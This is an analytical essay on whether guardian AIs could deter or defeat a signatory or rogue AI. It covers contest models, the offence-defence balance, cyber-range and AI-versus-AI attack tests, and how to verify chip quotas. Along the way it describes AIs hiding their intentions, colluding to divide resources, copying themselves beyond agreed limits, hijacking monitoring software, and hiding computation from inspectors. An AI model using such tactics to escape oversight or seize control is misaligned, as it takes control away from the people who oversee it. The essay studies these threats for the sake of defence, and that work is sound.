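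The guarantee rises in steps. A coalition with 60 percent of the players meets the condition only for k = 2, so the theorem guarantees it no more than half of the prize. A reply to Taylor showed that this cannot be improved in general, as a simple game illustrates. Each of five players picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays one dollar, and those who picked the other colour share the money. Suppose two allied players pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, the allies gain three dollars between them. If the three split two and one, the allies still gain 50 cents. The three therefore lose money whatever they pick, even though they are a 60 percent majority. If each player starts with a dollar, the three end up with at most half of the total.

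Taylor's proof also requires the majority to know the policy it is copying. Guardians would therefore have to learn the policy of a signatory AI that was trying to hide it, and Taylor notes that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. The proof does not require the large coalition to coordinate better than the small one, since each needs to coordinate only internally.

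Taylor also raises the problem that good moves depend on one's position. If an AI gains influence by buying a power plant next to its own data centre, a group on another continent gains little by buying the same plant. The group would have to copy the AI's general method for turning a position into resources, and Taylor did not know how anyone would infer such a method from another agent's behaviour.

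A single player faces similar difficulties. *Securing Equal Share* studies when a player in a symmetric game with n players can secure 1/n of the total. Playing an equilibrium strategy is not enough, because it is a best response when the other players play their part of the equilibrium, and they may not. In *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024), a coalition of all the other players can hold one player below an equal share, and further below if its members coordinate fully. Guardians who worked together might do this to a single signatory AI, but a lone guardian among colluding AIs would be in the weaker position.

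### What people cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. One is that developers might not solve alignment, which would leave no guardians. Some of the others would matter even if the guardians were loyal.

People are more fragile than AIs. They need food, clean air and protection from disease, while an AI can survive wherever its machines keep running. An AI could threaten to release a deadly virus, and guardians would have no equivalent threat. They could threaten its data centres, but an AI with hidden backups might see losing them as a setback rather than death.

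In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. But they have built up conventional and biological weapons, and Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause. The three AIs agree to leave Earth to people and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The weaker side can bargain for three quarters of space because it cares less about what a war would destroy. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the uneven division does not depend on them.

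Recklessness gives an AI another advantage. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* illustrates this with a small game. Player A assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to B's victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. Player B assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to the other two outcomes. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of disaster. If A passes, B has the same options with the same odds. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

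B would press if it had the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it would get by passing. A can foresee this and expects only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Although both players have the same button with the same odds, B wins without pressing it because B considers disaster no worse than defeat.

The result depends on how much A values B's victory. If that value were below 1.8, A would press the button itself. Guardians would therefore be more tempted to give in to an AI whose victory people could tolerate than to one whose victory would mean extinction. A signatory AI that understood this would have a reason to make moderate demands.

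Taylor's theorems assume a fixed total, and Wei Dai takes the game to show that strategy-stealing fails without one. Wars destroy resources, so one side can threaten destruction that the other wants to avoid. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the total would be close to fixed for anyone who cares mostly about the far future. Nearly all the resources that matter to such a person lie in the future, and he thinks rivals would waste only a small part of them in competing. Wei Dai answered that even when the parties reach a deal and destroy nothing, the side that can credibly threaten destruction gets better terms.

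Guardian AIs would protect people alive today, most of whom care a great deal about the next few decades. The total is far from fixed for them, so Wei Dai's objection is stronger here than in the debate with Greenblatt.

AIs may also coordinate more easily than people. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2's predecessor merge into one organisation of several hundred thousand running copies so that neither can betray the other. The 99 human groups in Christiano's argument would include rival governments and companies, and if they could not agree to act, they would be only as strong as their largest faction.

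People also spend resources on houses, holidays and medical care, while an AI with long-term goals could put almost everything into growth. Suppose guardians start with 90 percent of all capability and double their capability every six months, while the signatory AI doubles its own every five. The guardians' share would fall to 75 percent after about four years and to 50 percent after about eight, even if they never lost a fight. An agreement could slow the decline by limiting how fast the AI may grow, but the guardians would have to enforce that limit too.

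Some critics conclude that the assumption is almost entirely false and that nobody should reason from it. In one comparison, a slow cowboy in a duel plans to copy a fast one, but the fast one shoots first and kills him before he can. A defender of the assumption can reply that it requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone wait and copy, and that both cowboys could have drawn at once. But this reply fails if one of them does not know he is in a duel. An AI with 1 percent of the world's resources could hide its intentions until it was ready, and the owners of the other 99 percent would have no reason to act before then.

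Others defend the assumption as a way of finding problems. One commenter on Wei Dai's game pointed out that people who invoke strategy-stealing usually want to know why it fails in a particular case and by how much. By the commenter's count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures depend on the total not being fixed. The assumption is more useful for guardians when it is used this way. Nobody could safely choose a capability share by assuming that copying works, but each way copying can fail is a reason to want a larger share or a different kind of protection.

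### From capability share to the chance of winning

Economists who study contests often use a formula that turns strength into a chance of success. If guardians have strength G and their opponent has strength R, the chance s that the guardians prevail is

s = G^m/(G^m + R^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. When m is 1, the chance of winning equals the share of total strength, so guardians with 75 percent of the strength win 75 percent of the time. This resembles strategy-stealing, where each side expects to gain in proportion to what it has. When m is 2, the same guardians win 90 percent of the time. As m grows very large, the side with more strength becomes almost certain to win, as in Taylor's number-picking game.

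To deter a breach, guardians must both detect and punish it with probability at least c. If they detect a fraction d of breaches, s must be at least c/d. The poor bargain from the earlier example requires a c of 0.90 and the good bargain requires 0.40. The table combines this condition with the formula to show the capability share that guardians would need in each case.

| Bargain | Breaches detected | Required s | Share needed, m = 1 | Share needed, m = 2 | Share needed, m = 4 |
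|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | All | 0.90 | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Poor | 95% | 0.95 | 95% | 81% | 67% |
| Poor | 80% | Above 1 | None is enough | None is enough | None is enough |
| Good | All | 0.40 | 40% | 45% | 47% |
| Good | 80% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Good | 50% | 0.80 | 80% | 67% | 59% |

If detection is below the required c, as in the third row, no capability share is enough, and buying guardians more chips to fight with would waste money. For the good bargain at m = 1, raising detection from 50 to 80 percent lowers the share needed from 80 to 50 percent.

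Minimum deterrence corresponds to the good bargain, where guardians can deter even if they lose more often than they win. Superiority corresponds to the poor bargain, where they must nearly always win. With perfect detection, the two require shares of 40 and 90 percent at m = 1, but the gap narrows to 47 and 63 percent at m = 4. If small advantages are decisive, guardians slightly too weak for minimum deterrence will rarely win, and guardians moderately stronger than their opponent will be close to superiority.

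When capability advantages are more decisive, misjudging the guardians' share is also more dangerous. Guardians that believe they hold half of all capability might hold anywhere from 45 to 55 percent. Their chance of prevailing would then be between 45 and 55 percent at m = 1, but between 31 and 69 percent at m = 4.

Giving guardians a large share of capability may also raise the share they need, because an AI facing overwhelming guardians has more reason to fear that people will stop paying it once they no longer have to. In the earlier example, such doubts raised the required c for the good bargain from 0.40 to 0.70. With 80 percent detection and m at 1, guardians would then need 88 percent of all capability instead of 50. People would have to keep the AI's trust while making the guardians stronger, or part of the added capability would only offset the lost trust.

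The formula reduces each side's strength to one number and assumes that one side wins, so it cannot represent a war that ruins both. It also gives a unit of strength the same weight on either side, although people's fragility may help the attacker. If each unit of the AI's strength counted as much as three of the guardians', the guardians would need a share of 90 percent instead of 75 to have a 90 percent chance of prevailing at m = 2. The offence–defence balance could therefore matter as much as the share itself.

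Building strength also uses up resources. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Wei Dai applied the m = 1 version of the formula to a contest over two galaxies. Two players each own half of the first galaxy and can burn any part of it to compete for the second. Each does best to burn half of what it has. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they could have done without burning anything, and a quarter of all the resources is gone. With m = 2, each does best to burn everything it started with. Guardians and a signatory AI could waste resources in the same way by trying to outgrow each other, so both might gain from an agreement to limit their strength, provided that each could verify the other's.

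### What should count as capability?

Computing power is the easiest part of AI capability to count, since advanced chips need factories, buildings and electricity. But software affects how much work each chip does. If guardians hold 60 percent of the chips, and a signatory AI holds the other 40 percent but has algorithms that get twice as much work from each chip, the guardians' effective share is only 43 percent.

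Counting running systems is less reliable, because a thousand copies of a weak model may be unable to stop one copy of a strong one, and a model's loyalty may vary from task to task. *dynamical models of ai governability*, by the AI research organisation EleutherAI, addresses the second problem by counting behaviour per task. EleutherAI argues that labelling a model that acts uncooperatively 5 percent of the time as simply "cooperative" or "uncooperative" would discard important information. Likewise, a guardian that ignored one breach in twenty would be only partly loyal.

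EleutherAI's model covers the AI labour that builds new AI systems and whether that labour supports or undermines human oversight. It does not discuss agreements or guardians. It measures labour by its effect on progress, not by chip-hours or words processed. If removing all AI labour would roughly halve progress, then AI labour equals human labour. People could define guardians' strength similarly, by how much more often a signatory AI would get away with a breach if the guardians were switched off. They could estimate this in staged exercises, though a real opponent might do things nobody had thought to stage.

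The model is also a reason to expect guardians' share to fall. EleutherAI assumes that cooperative and uncooperative AI labour reproduce equally well, partly based on Christiano's assumption. It adds "leakage", which means that developers and cooperative AIs sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident. The reverse doesn't happen, so the uncooperative share of labour grows unless monitoring catches and corrects these systems. In the central estimate, that share settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage would bring the share just under the threshold, as would making detection and repair three to six times more effective.

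If 25 percent of the labour were uncooperative and all of it joined a single fight against the rest, guardians would have a 75 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and 90 percent at m = 2. The true odds could be better, because uncooperative labour might not act together, or worse, because much of the cooperative labour would be doing something other than guarding. The inputs are also highly uncertain, and EleutherAI says the model should not be used to pick out one likely future.

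Developers often describe their lead in months. In EleutherAI's simple extrapolation, effective AI labour grows tenfold in about 1.4 years, doubling roughly every five months. If two developers followed that path a month apart, the leader would have about 15 percent more effective labour, or 53 percent of their combined total. A six-month lead would give it 70 percent. At m = 4, the leader would win 64 percent of contests with a one-month lead and 97 percent with a six-month lead. If growth slowed so that doubling took a year, a six-month lead would give the leader only 59 percent of the combined labour.

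Theft can also erase a lead of months at once. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China's leading company is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal an American model. Openly released models also limit the guardians' lead, because a rogue AI or its human allies can download the best of them. Guardians built on closed models can therefore be no further ahead of such an opponent than closed models are ahead of open ones.

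The share guardians would need depends as much on the total it is measured against as on the unit. The scenario ends with the AIs designing an enforcer, Consensus-1, which must run on a majority of the world's AI chips. While factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI computing power and try to keep undeclared computing below 5 percent. If Consensus-1 eventually ran on 51 percent of chips and its only opponents were hidden systems on 5 percent, it would have about ten times their computing power and a 91 percent chance of winning at m = 1. If the AIs on the remaining 44 percent joined the hidden systems, that chance would fall to 51 percent.

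## Can guardians defend people against a stronger AI?

Guardians may be able to hold out against a stronger opponent if defending is cheaper than attacking. The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack of a given cost. If guardians can block a million-dollar attack for 100,000 dollars, they can hold out with less money than the attacker. But if blocking it costs ten million, they may fail even with far more computing power. The balance also differs between kinds of attack, so an AI that fails to break into a power station might still be able to spread a virus.

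A stronger AI here means one whose individual copies are more capable than the guardians. It may still run on fewer chips than they do, and some arguments that a weaker defender can succeed depend on this.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that the balance between attack and defence can depend on how much the two sides spend. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. Strategists often describe the balance as a fixed ratio instead, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence.

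The cyberattack model concerns software flaws that the software's developers do not know about. Suppose a system has N such flaws. An attacker finds A of them, while defenders find and repair D, and neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. On average, the attacker then has

A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that it can use. The table applies this formula to guardians protecting a system with ten flaws.

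| Flaws the guardians find | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many (at most ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the guardians and the attacker have each searched only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Once the guardians have found nearly every flaw, the attacker has little left to exploit, even if it searches twice as well. But guardians that have found only half the flaws are in a poor position. If there are ten flaws and the guardians have found five, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that works, whereas it would need to find all ten if the guardians had found nine.

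A much stronger AI might not fit this model, in which either side could find every flaw with enough effort. If the AI understood two flaws that guardians could never recognise, it could keep using both however long the guardians searched. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the contest, but real developers keep adding them. In the guardians' favour, highly optimised search tools might tend to find the same flaws as each other, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defender.

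In the invasion model, the defender spreads its army along a front and the attacker concentrates its forces where it likes. In one example, the front has ten points, and each side can fit at most one unit of troops at each point. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers at a point to break through there. If both sides have two units, the attacker can get 1.2 units through. If both have five, the defender can put half a unit at every point. The attacker would then need to fit more than one unit at a point, so even a far larger army could not break through. Guardians might use the same effect to protect a building with few entrances. But the model covers only one round of fighting, and a patient AI could attack again each time it learned something. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the pattern to hold over further rounds, though they had not studied this in depth.

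Missile defence is an exception to this pattern. Suppose each interceptor stops its target 80 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. The defender cannot pack interceptors tightly enough to block every missile because they would get in each other's way. More spending should eventually help a defender that can cover every route of attack, provided that full cover stops an attack. Guardians might achieve full cover at a data centre, but it would be harder against a disease because every person is a possible point of entry. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

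Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is more optimistic about new technology in general. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises his evidence that attackers and defenders in computer security and biology both became far more capable over the last century, but that attacks did not become more common relative to how much people used the technology. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects to another part of his evidence, a graph of deaths in conflict, because deaths also depend on how often anyone chooses to attack. A world where attacking was easy but nobody wanted a war would look safe. The record also covers people fighting other people, so it is weak evidence about an opponent much cleverer than its victims.

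### What helps and hinders a weaker defender

Guardians can use infrastructure openly, while a rogue AI has to steal it or use it secretly. Guardians can rent data centres, ask a power company to cut off a building and inspect a network from the inside. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in AISI's own cloud systems. An outside attacker would have had to break in first to inspect those systems from the inside.

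People can also help guardians in ways that do not depend on the guardians' intelligence, such as unplugging a server or refusing a delivery. A rogue AI could get people to help it by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, but those who knew what they were doing would risk prison.

Guardians can also install sensors, store backups and rehearse before the AI becomes dangerous. They could prepare more thoroughly for a signatory AI than for a rogue AI that appeared without warning, because the agreement could require the signatory to run only on declared machines and to give guardians access to them.

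Many of the guardians' handicaps come from having people to protect and obey. In a comment on an introductory essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Max Ra listed the advantages an out-of-control AI would have. It could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also would not have to coordinate different groups of people.

The law also restricts guardians. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that does what its owners intend acts for people or companies who are liable for breaking the law. Such an AI might find a rogue copy on a hospital's computers and have no legal right to delete it. If it deleted the copy anyway, the public might turn against it. The post describes a scenario in which the backlash is so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to keep operating outside the law.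 Governments could avoid some of these problems by passing emergency powers in advance, as they do for police and fire services. A signatory AI could also consent in its agreement to searches of its own machines, but it could not give consent for the hospital's.

Waiting for approval may do even more harm. Suppose an AI that has broken its agreement doubles the number of computers it controls every ten minutes. If an official takes an hour to approve a response, the AI will control 64 times as many computers as at the start. After two hours, it will control 4,096 times as many. People could authorise some reversible steps beforehand, such as disconnecting a machine from the network, and keep their veto over more destructive ones.

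The attacker also chooses the target. If guardians protect 100 sites and each site has an independent 99 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all 100 survive is about 37 percent. This matters most when losing a single site would be catastrophic, since guardians can accept some losses among sites that people could rebuild.

### Byrnes's argument that good AGIs would often fail

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would fail in many scenarios to protect the world from badly behaved ones. It covers AGIs outside human control, whether or not they had agreed to anything, and several parts of its argument apply differently to guardians.

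He starts with an imbalance between offence and defence. If releasing a virus is much easier than protecting everyone from it, a good AGI could be as capable as a bad one and still fail. The best reply is that the imbalance may not last, because once defenders can cover nearly every route of attack, they gain from further investment. This reply is fairly strong for software but weak for disease, and it does not help in the years before defenders have covered enough routes.

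Byrnes also argues that people would not trust good AGIs enough to let them defend effectively. A government might refuse to let an AI enter private networks or control weapons because it could not be sure whose side the AI was on. But people could extend trust gradually if the early attackers were weak, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons to expect that some would be. An AI that expects deletion may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. Others might misjudge their chances or pursue goals that fall short of world domination. Guardians could build a record against such opponents, but that record would be limited evidence of how guardians would behave with much greater powers.

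Byrnes also thinks good AGIs would lack resources. People with aligned AIs may own most of the world's computing power, as Christiano's strategy-stealing argument assumes, but guardians would receive only the share that people could spare from other uses, while a bad AGI could devote everything it had to attacking.

Another difficulty is that good AGIs may have to prevent bad ones from being built, because a defence that begins after their release could come too late. Prevention is easier while an AGI needs a large data centre that inspectors can find. It becomes harder if better algorithms let one run on ordinary hardware. The human brain uses about 20 watts, which suggests that general intelligence does not need a power station. This difficulty is smaller for guardians enforcing an agreement, because the signatory AI already exists, people know about it, and the task is to stop it from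 growing or copying itself beyond the agreed limits. Guardians would still need some other protection from AIs that never signed an agreement.

Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is more optimistic about blocking an AI when it tries to do harm. Byrnes instead considers more extreme measures: using force to prevent anyone from building an AGI, building a massive defence after an AGI has caused a catastrophe, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning they would not let people correct them or shut them down. He thinks all of these are unlikely to happen, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and a small mistake in carrying out such a plan could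 be disastrous.

A guardian that ignored corrections would not have to wait for approval, and an attacker could not disable it by deceiving the officials in charge. But, as with the Sysop and the AI Nanny, people could not stop it if it had the wrong goals.

Deterrence is another answer to Byrnes. An AI that has signed a good bargain risks losing it by attacking, while a rogue AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does has nothing to lose. Byrnes's argument is therefore more serious for guardians acting as a last line of defence than for guardians enforcing a generous bargain.

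### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It examines nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global Internet, and specialised AI tools. It leaves out deterrence, coercion and persuasion, as well as local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. The paper does not discuss agreements with AIs, but people would face much the same problem if an AI broke one by copying itself across the world.

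Vermeer uses "AI tools" to mean narrow systems with little or no freedom to pursue aims of their own. One of the two he describes, "digital vermin", comes from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. The idea is to treat the world's computers as an ecosystem in which the rogue AI is a rapidly spreading species, and to introduce a pest that competes with it. The vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing time on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. Criminals already do something similar when they secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

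Digital vermin would need enough hacking skill to enter a computer and keep running there. Vermeer thinks this is reasonable to assume, because the rogue AI would presumably have shown that AI systems can acquire the skill. The vermin would also have to modify themselves quickly enough to spread into new systems and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them, and he is unsure whether they could. Ideally, they would have a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, since stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up, and the AI could discover the switch and use it against the vermin. But without one, people might defeat a rogue AI and be left with self-modifying programs on the computers that hospitals, banks and the guardians depend on.

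A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need the rogue AI's ability to enter computers and remain there, and it would have to disrupt, contain or remove an adaptable opponent with large computing resources. It would also have to stay under human control or share human aims. Vermeer mainly worries that a system might not be able to have both the power to win and the restraints that keep it under control. A hunter without the rogue AI's independence might be too slow or too predictable to beat it. Other AIs could act as guardrails by watching the hunter, but they might also weaken it.

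Vermeer sees one possible solution, which is for the hunters to have more computing power than the rogue AI. A rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defences, while people could give hunters whole data centres. If human control cut the useful work a hunter did with each chip to a fifth of what the rogue AI achieved, hunters with five times as many chips could do as much work in total. This helps only if, as Vermeer assumes, capability depends in practice on available computing power. More chips would not help if the rogue AI won by discovering a method of attack that the hunters could not understand.

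He recommends thinking of the options as layers. Hunters might attack the rogue AI first, Internet restrictions could then stop it from spreading again, and explosions in space would be the last resort. The order matters because an Internet shutdown would also prevent hunters from reaching new machines. Guardians enforcing an agreement could avoid part of this problem by placing hunters on the signatory AI's declared machines when it signed. The hunters would then have authorised access, though they would still have to find any undeclared copies.

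Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread globally. He considers the AI tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative and risky. He therefore calls for more research and for planning with other countries before a crisis, and he emphasizes preventing such an AI from appearing most of all.

### What network-attack tests show

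Researchers have not tested guardians against a signatory AI that broke a real agreement. The closest evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or AI models can practise attacks. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack on this network in which an AI agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and take apart unfamiliar software. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

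In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the equipment. A month later, a newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

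Neither range had active defenders or security tools that companies often use, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and directed it to attack. AISI concluded from the April results that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The results therefore cannot show how often guardians would stop such an attack, or how much the attacker would have to slow down to avoid notice.

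The missing alarms matter a great deal when an attacker can try again. With a 30 percent chance of success each time and no penalty for failure, an AI that made ten independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If guardians had a 50 percent chance of catching the AI after each failure and permanently stopping it, its chance of ever succeeding would fall to 46 percent. If they had a 90 percent chance of catching it, its chance of success would be about 32 percent, little more than with a single attempt.

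*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of attack exercises, includes some defences on individual machines. The AI systems tested on it altered their malicious code to get past those defences, exploited real flaws in websites, and moved through networks like those of large companies. Such defences follow rules set in advance, so they are easier to beat than an opponent that studies the attack and changes its response.

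According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, guardians running on a model six months behind the attacker's would face an opponent about 2.4 times as capable on this measure.

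Some people doubt that the test results predict much about real attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of disaster. It is weaker evidence about guardians' chances, because a model that mostly does what its users ask might never attempt the kind of attack that a hostile AI would choose for itself.

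### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into two simulated networks, one of a company and one of a military organisation. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI agents could imitate well-known state-linked hacking groups, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five groups from Russia, China and North Korea. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a specialised model from the security company Alias Robotics, which employs several of the researchers. They carried out 20 runs in all.

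The defender always started 30 minutes before the attacker. It used that time to change passwords, set up firewalls and check the machines' configurations. It then watched security alerts, and when it noticed an intrusion it could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate parts of the network. Each run lasted about six hours. Balassone and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker gained control of the whole network domain or took over at least three machines by moving from one to another.

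The attackers won all ten runs on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time. On the military network, the defenders won or reached a stalemate in all ten. Neither the defending model nor the hacking group the attacker imitated changed who won. If alias2-mini is the weaker model, as its name suggests, then a defender weaker than the attacker held the military network, while one as capable as the attacker still lost the company network.

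This seems to support the argument for prepared positions, since the design of the network mattered more than which model defended it. But the military network is hard to attack even without a defender. In earlier work, an unopposed AI needed about 48 hours in total to take it over completely, compared with four for the company network. In the newer experiments, the attacker had only about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues say a longer run would not have changed the results because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. The repeated scans are some evidence for this, but without an undefended run of the same length, it is hard to tell how much the defender contributed to the success.

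In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a program the defender used to manage and monitor its machines, and sent commands through it. The attackers' instructions about the hacking groups did not include this tactic. Guardians could be vulnerable in the same way, because the software that lets them inspect and disconnect every machine would be very useful to an intruder. Wider access would help guardians respond to attacks but would make a takeover of their own systems more damaging.

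The tests covered only two networks, and even on the military one, ten runs without a defeat are consistent with an attacker that succeeds about a quarter of the time, assuming the runs were independent. That is too little evidence to rely on if guardians have to win almost every fight.

An imperfect defence could still deter an AI with a good bargain. In the same team's earlier experiments, AI defenders reduced attackers' success rates by between 0 and 55 percent compared with undefended networks. Suppose a signatory AI would succeed in 60 percent of its attacks without a defender, and that guardians catch and punish it whenever it fails. A 55 percent reduction would leave it with a 27 percent chance of success and a 73 percent chance of punishment. That is well above the 40 percent needed to protect the good bargain in the earlier example, but below the 90 percent needed for the poor one.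 A defender that made no difference would leave the chance of punishment at exactly 40 percent, so even a slightly stronger AI would gain by breaking the good bargain.

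## How would guardians detect a breach?

People who hope to enforce an agreement with an AI should choose terms that guardians can observe, such as a promise to run on no more than 10,000 chips. Chips leave traces because they take up space, draw power and give off heat, and somebody manufactured and sold every one of them. Nobody can check whether an AI keeps a promise never to want more than 10,000 chips.

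### Which promises can guardians check?

| What the AI promises | What guardians could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| To run on no more than a set number of chips | Chip counts, electricity use, sales records | Chips at a secret site |
| Not to train a successor above a set size | Records of what each chip did, traffic between chips | A smaller successor that better algorithms make just as capable |
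| Not to copy itself outside declared data centres | Outgoing network traffic | A copy that leaves slowly, or on a hard drive |
| To report every security flaw it knows of | The flaws it reports | The flaws it keeps to itself |
| Not to seek political influence | Payments, recorded conversations | Persuasion that looks like ordinary advice |
| To wish people well | Its behaviour | Its motives |

People can sometimes replace a promise that guardians can't check with one they can. Instead of asking an AI not to seek political influence, they could forbid it to pay political campaigns and require it to talk to officials only through a recorded channel. But the AI could obey both rules and still win officials over with useful advice. A breach involving a security flaw may be detected later, if an attacker exploits a flaw the AI must have known about. People can then withhold money they have not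 yet paid, which is one advantage of the escrow in Redwood Research's proposed deal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses a similar problem in studying how governments could check each other's AI projects. Ideally, governments would ban dangerous AI development, but nobody can yet define it well enough for an inspector to recognise it. The paper therefore concentrates on the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure. Scher and Thiergart expect size to become a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. A chip quota has the same weakness, so people could write a quota that falls over time into the agreement at the start, which would be easier than asking a stronger AI to accept a cut later.

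### Where would the evidence come from?

Scher and Thiergart wrote about agreements between governments, and assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. A signatory AI would probably run in data centres that people own, so inspectors might not need a foreign government's permission to enter. But it might also hack the instruments that inspectors rely on, and it could quickly copy itself to another country.

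The simplest evidence is a count of the chips. Inspectors could visit each declared data centre, compare the chips' identifiers with a register and install cameras to check that no chips leave. A server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server.

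The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so an AI that extracted the key could have another machine answer instead. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a capable state. They suggest sealing each chip in a box with a second, simpler processor that both sides trust. Tampering with the box would destroy the chip. They estimate that engineers would need one or two years to develop a version that proves a chip's location, and about another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips.

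Electricity use shows how hard chips are working, and training a model may produce a different pattern from running one. A cheater might disguise the difference by training about 20 percent more slowly. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once while recording the power use. They would then need to reread it only if the power use changed or the operator made major changes to the workload.

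Audits can show what a data centre's chips did. The operator would keep a register of every job, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of those jobs on machines they trusted. If the register listed a month's work in 1,000 parts and 20 of the entries were false, inspectors who repeated 100 parts would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

Inspectors would compare the work they had verified with the most the chips could have done. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 6.8 million, the remaining 400,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs two million. But the same gap every month would add up to two million in five months, so guardians would have to keep a running total.

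A cheater could also pass off unreported computation as ordinary inefficiency. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so an honest operator might report a job of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, leaving a third of the chips' work out of the register.

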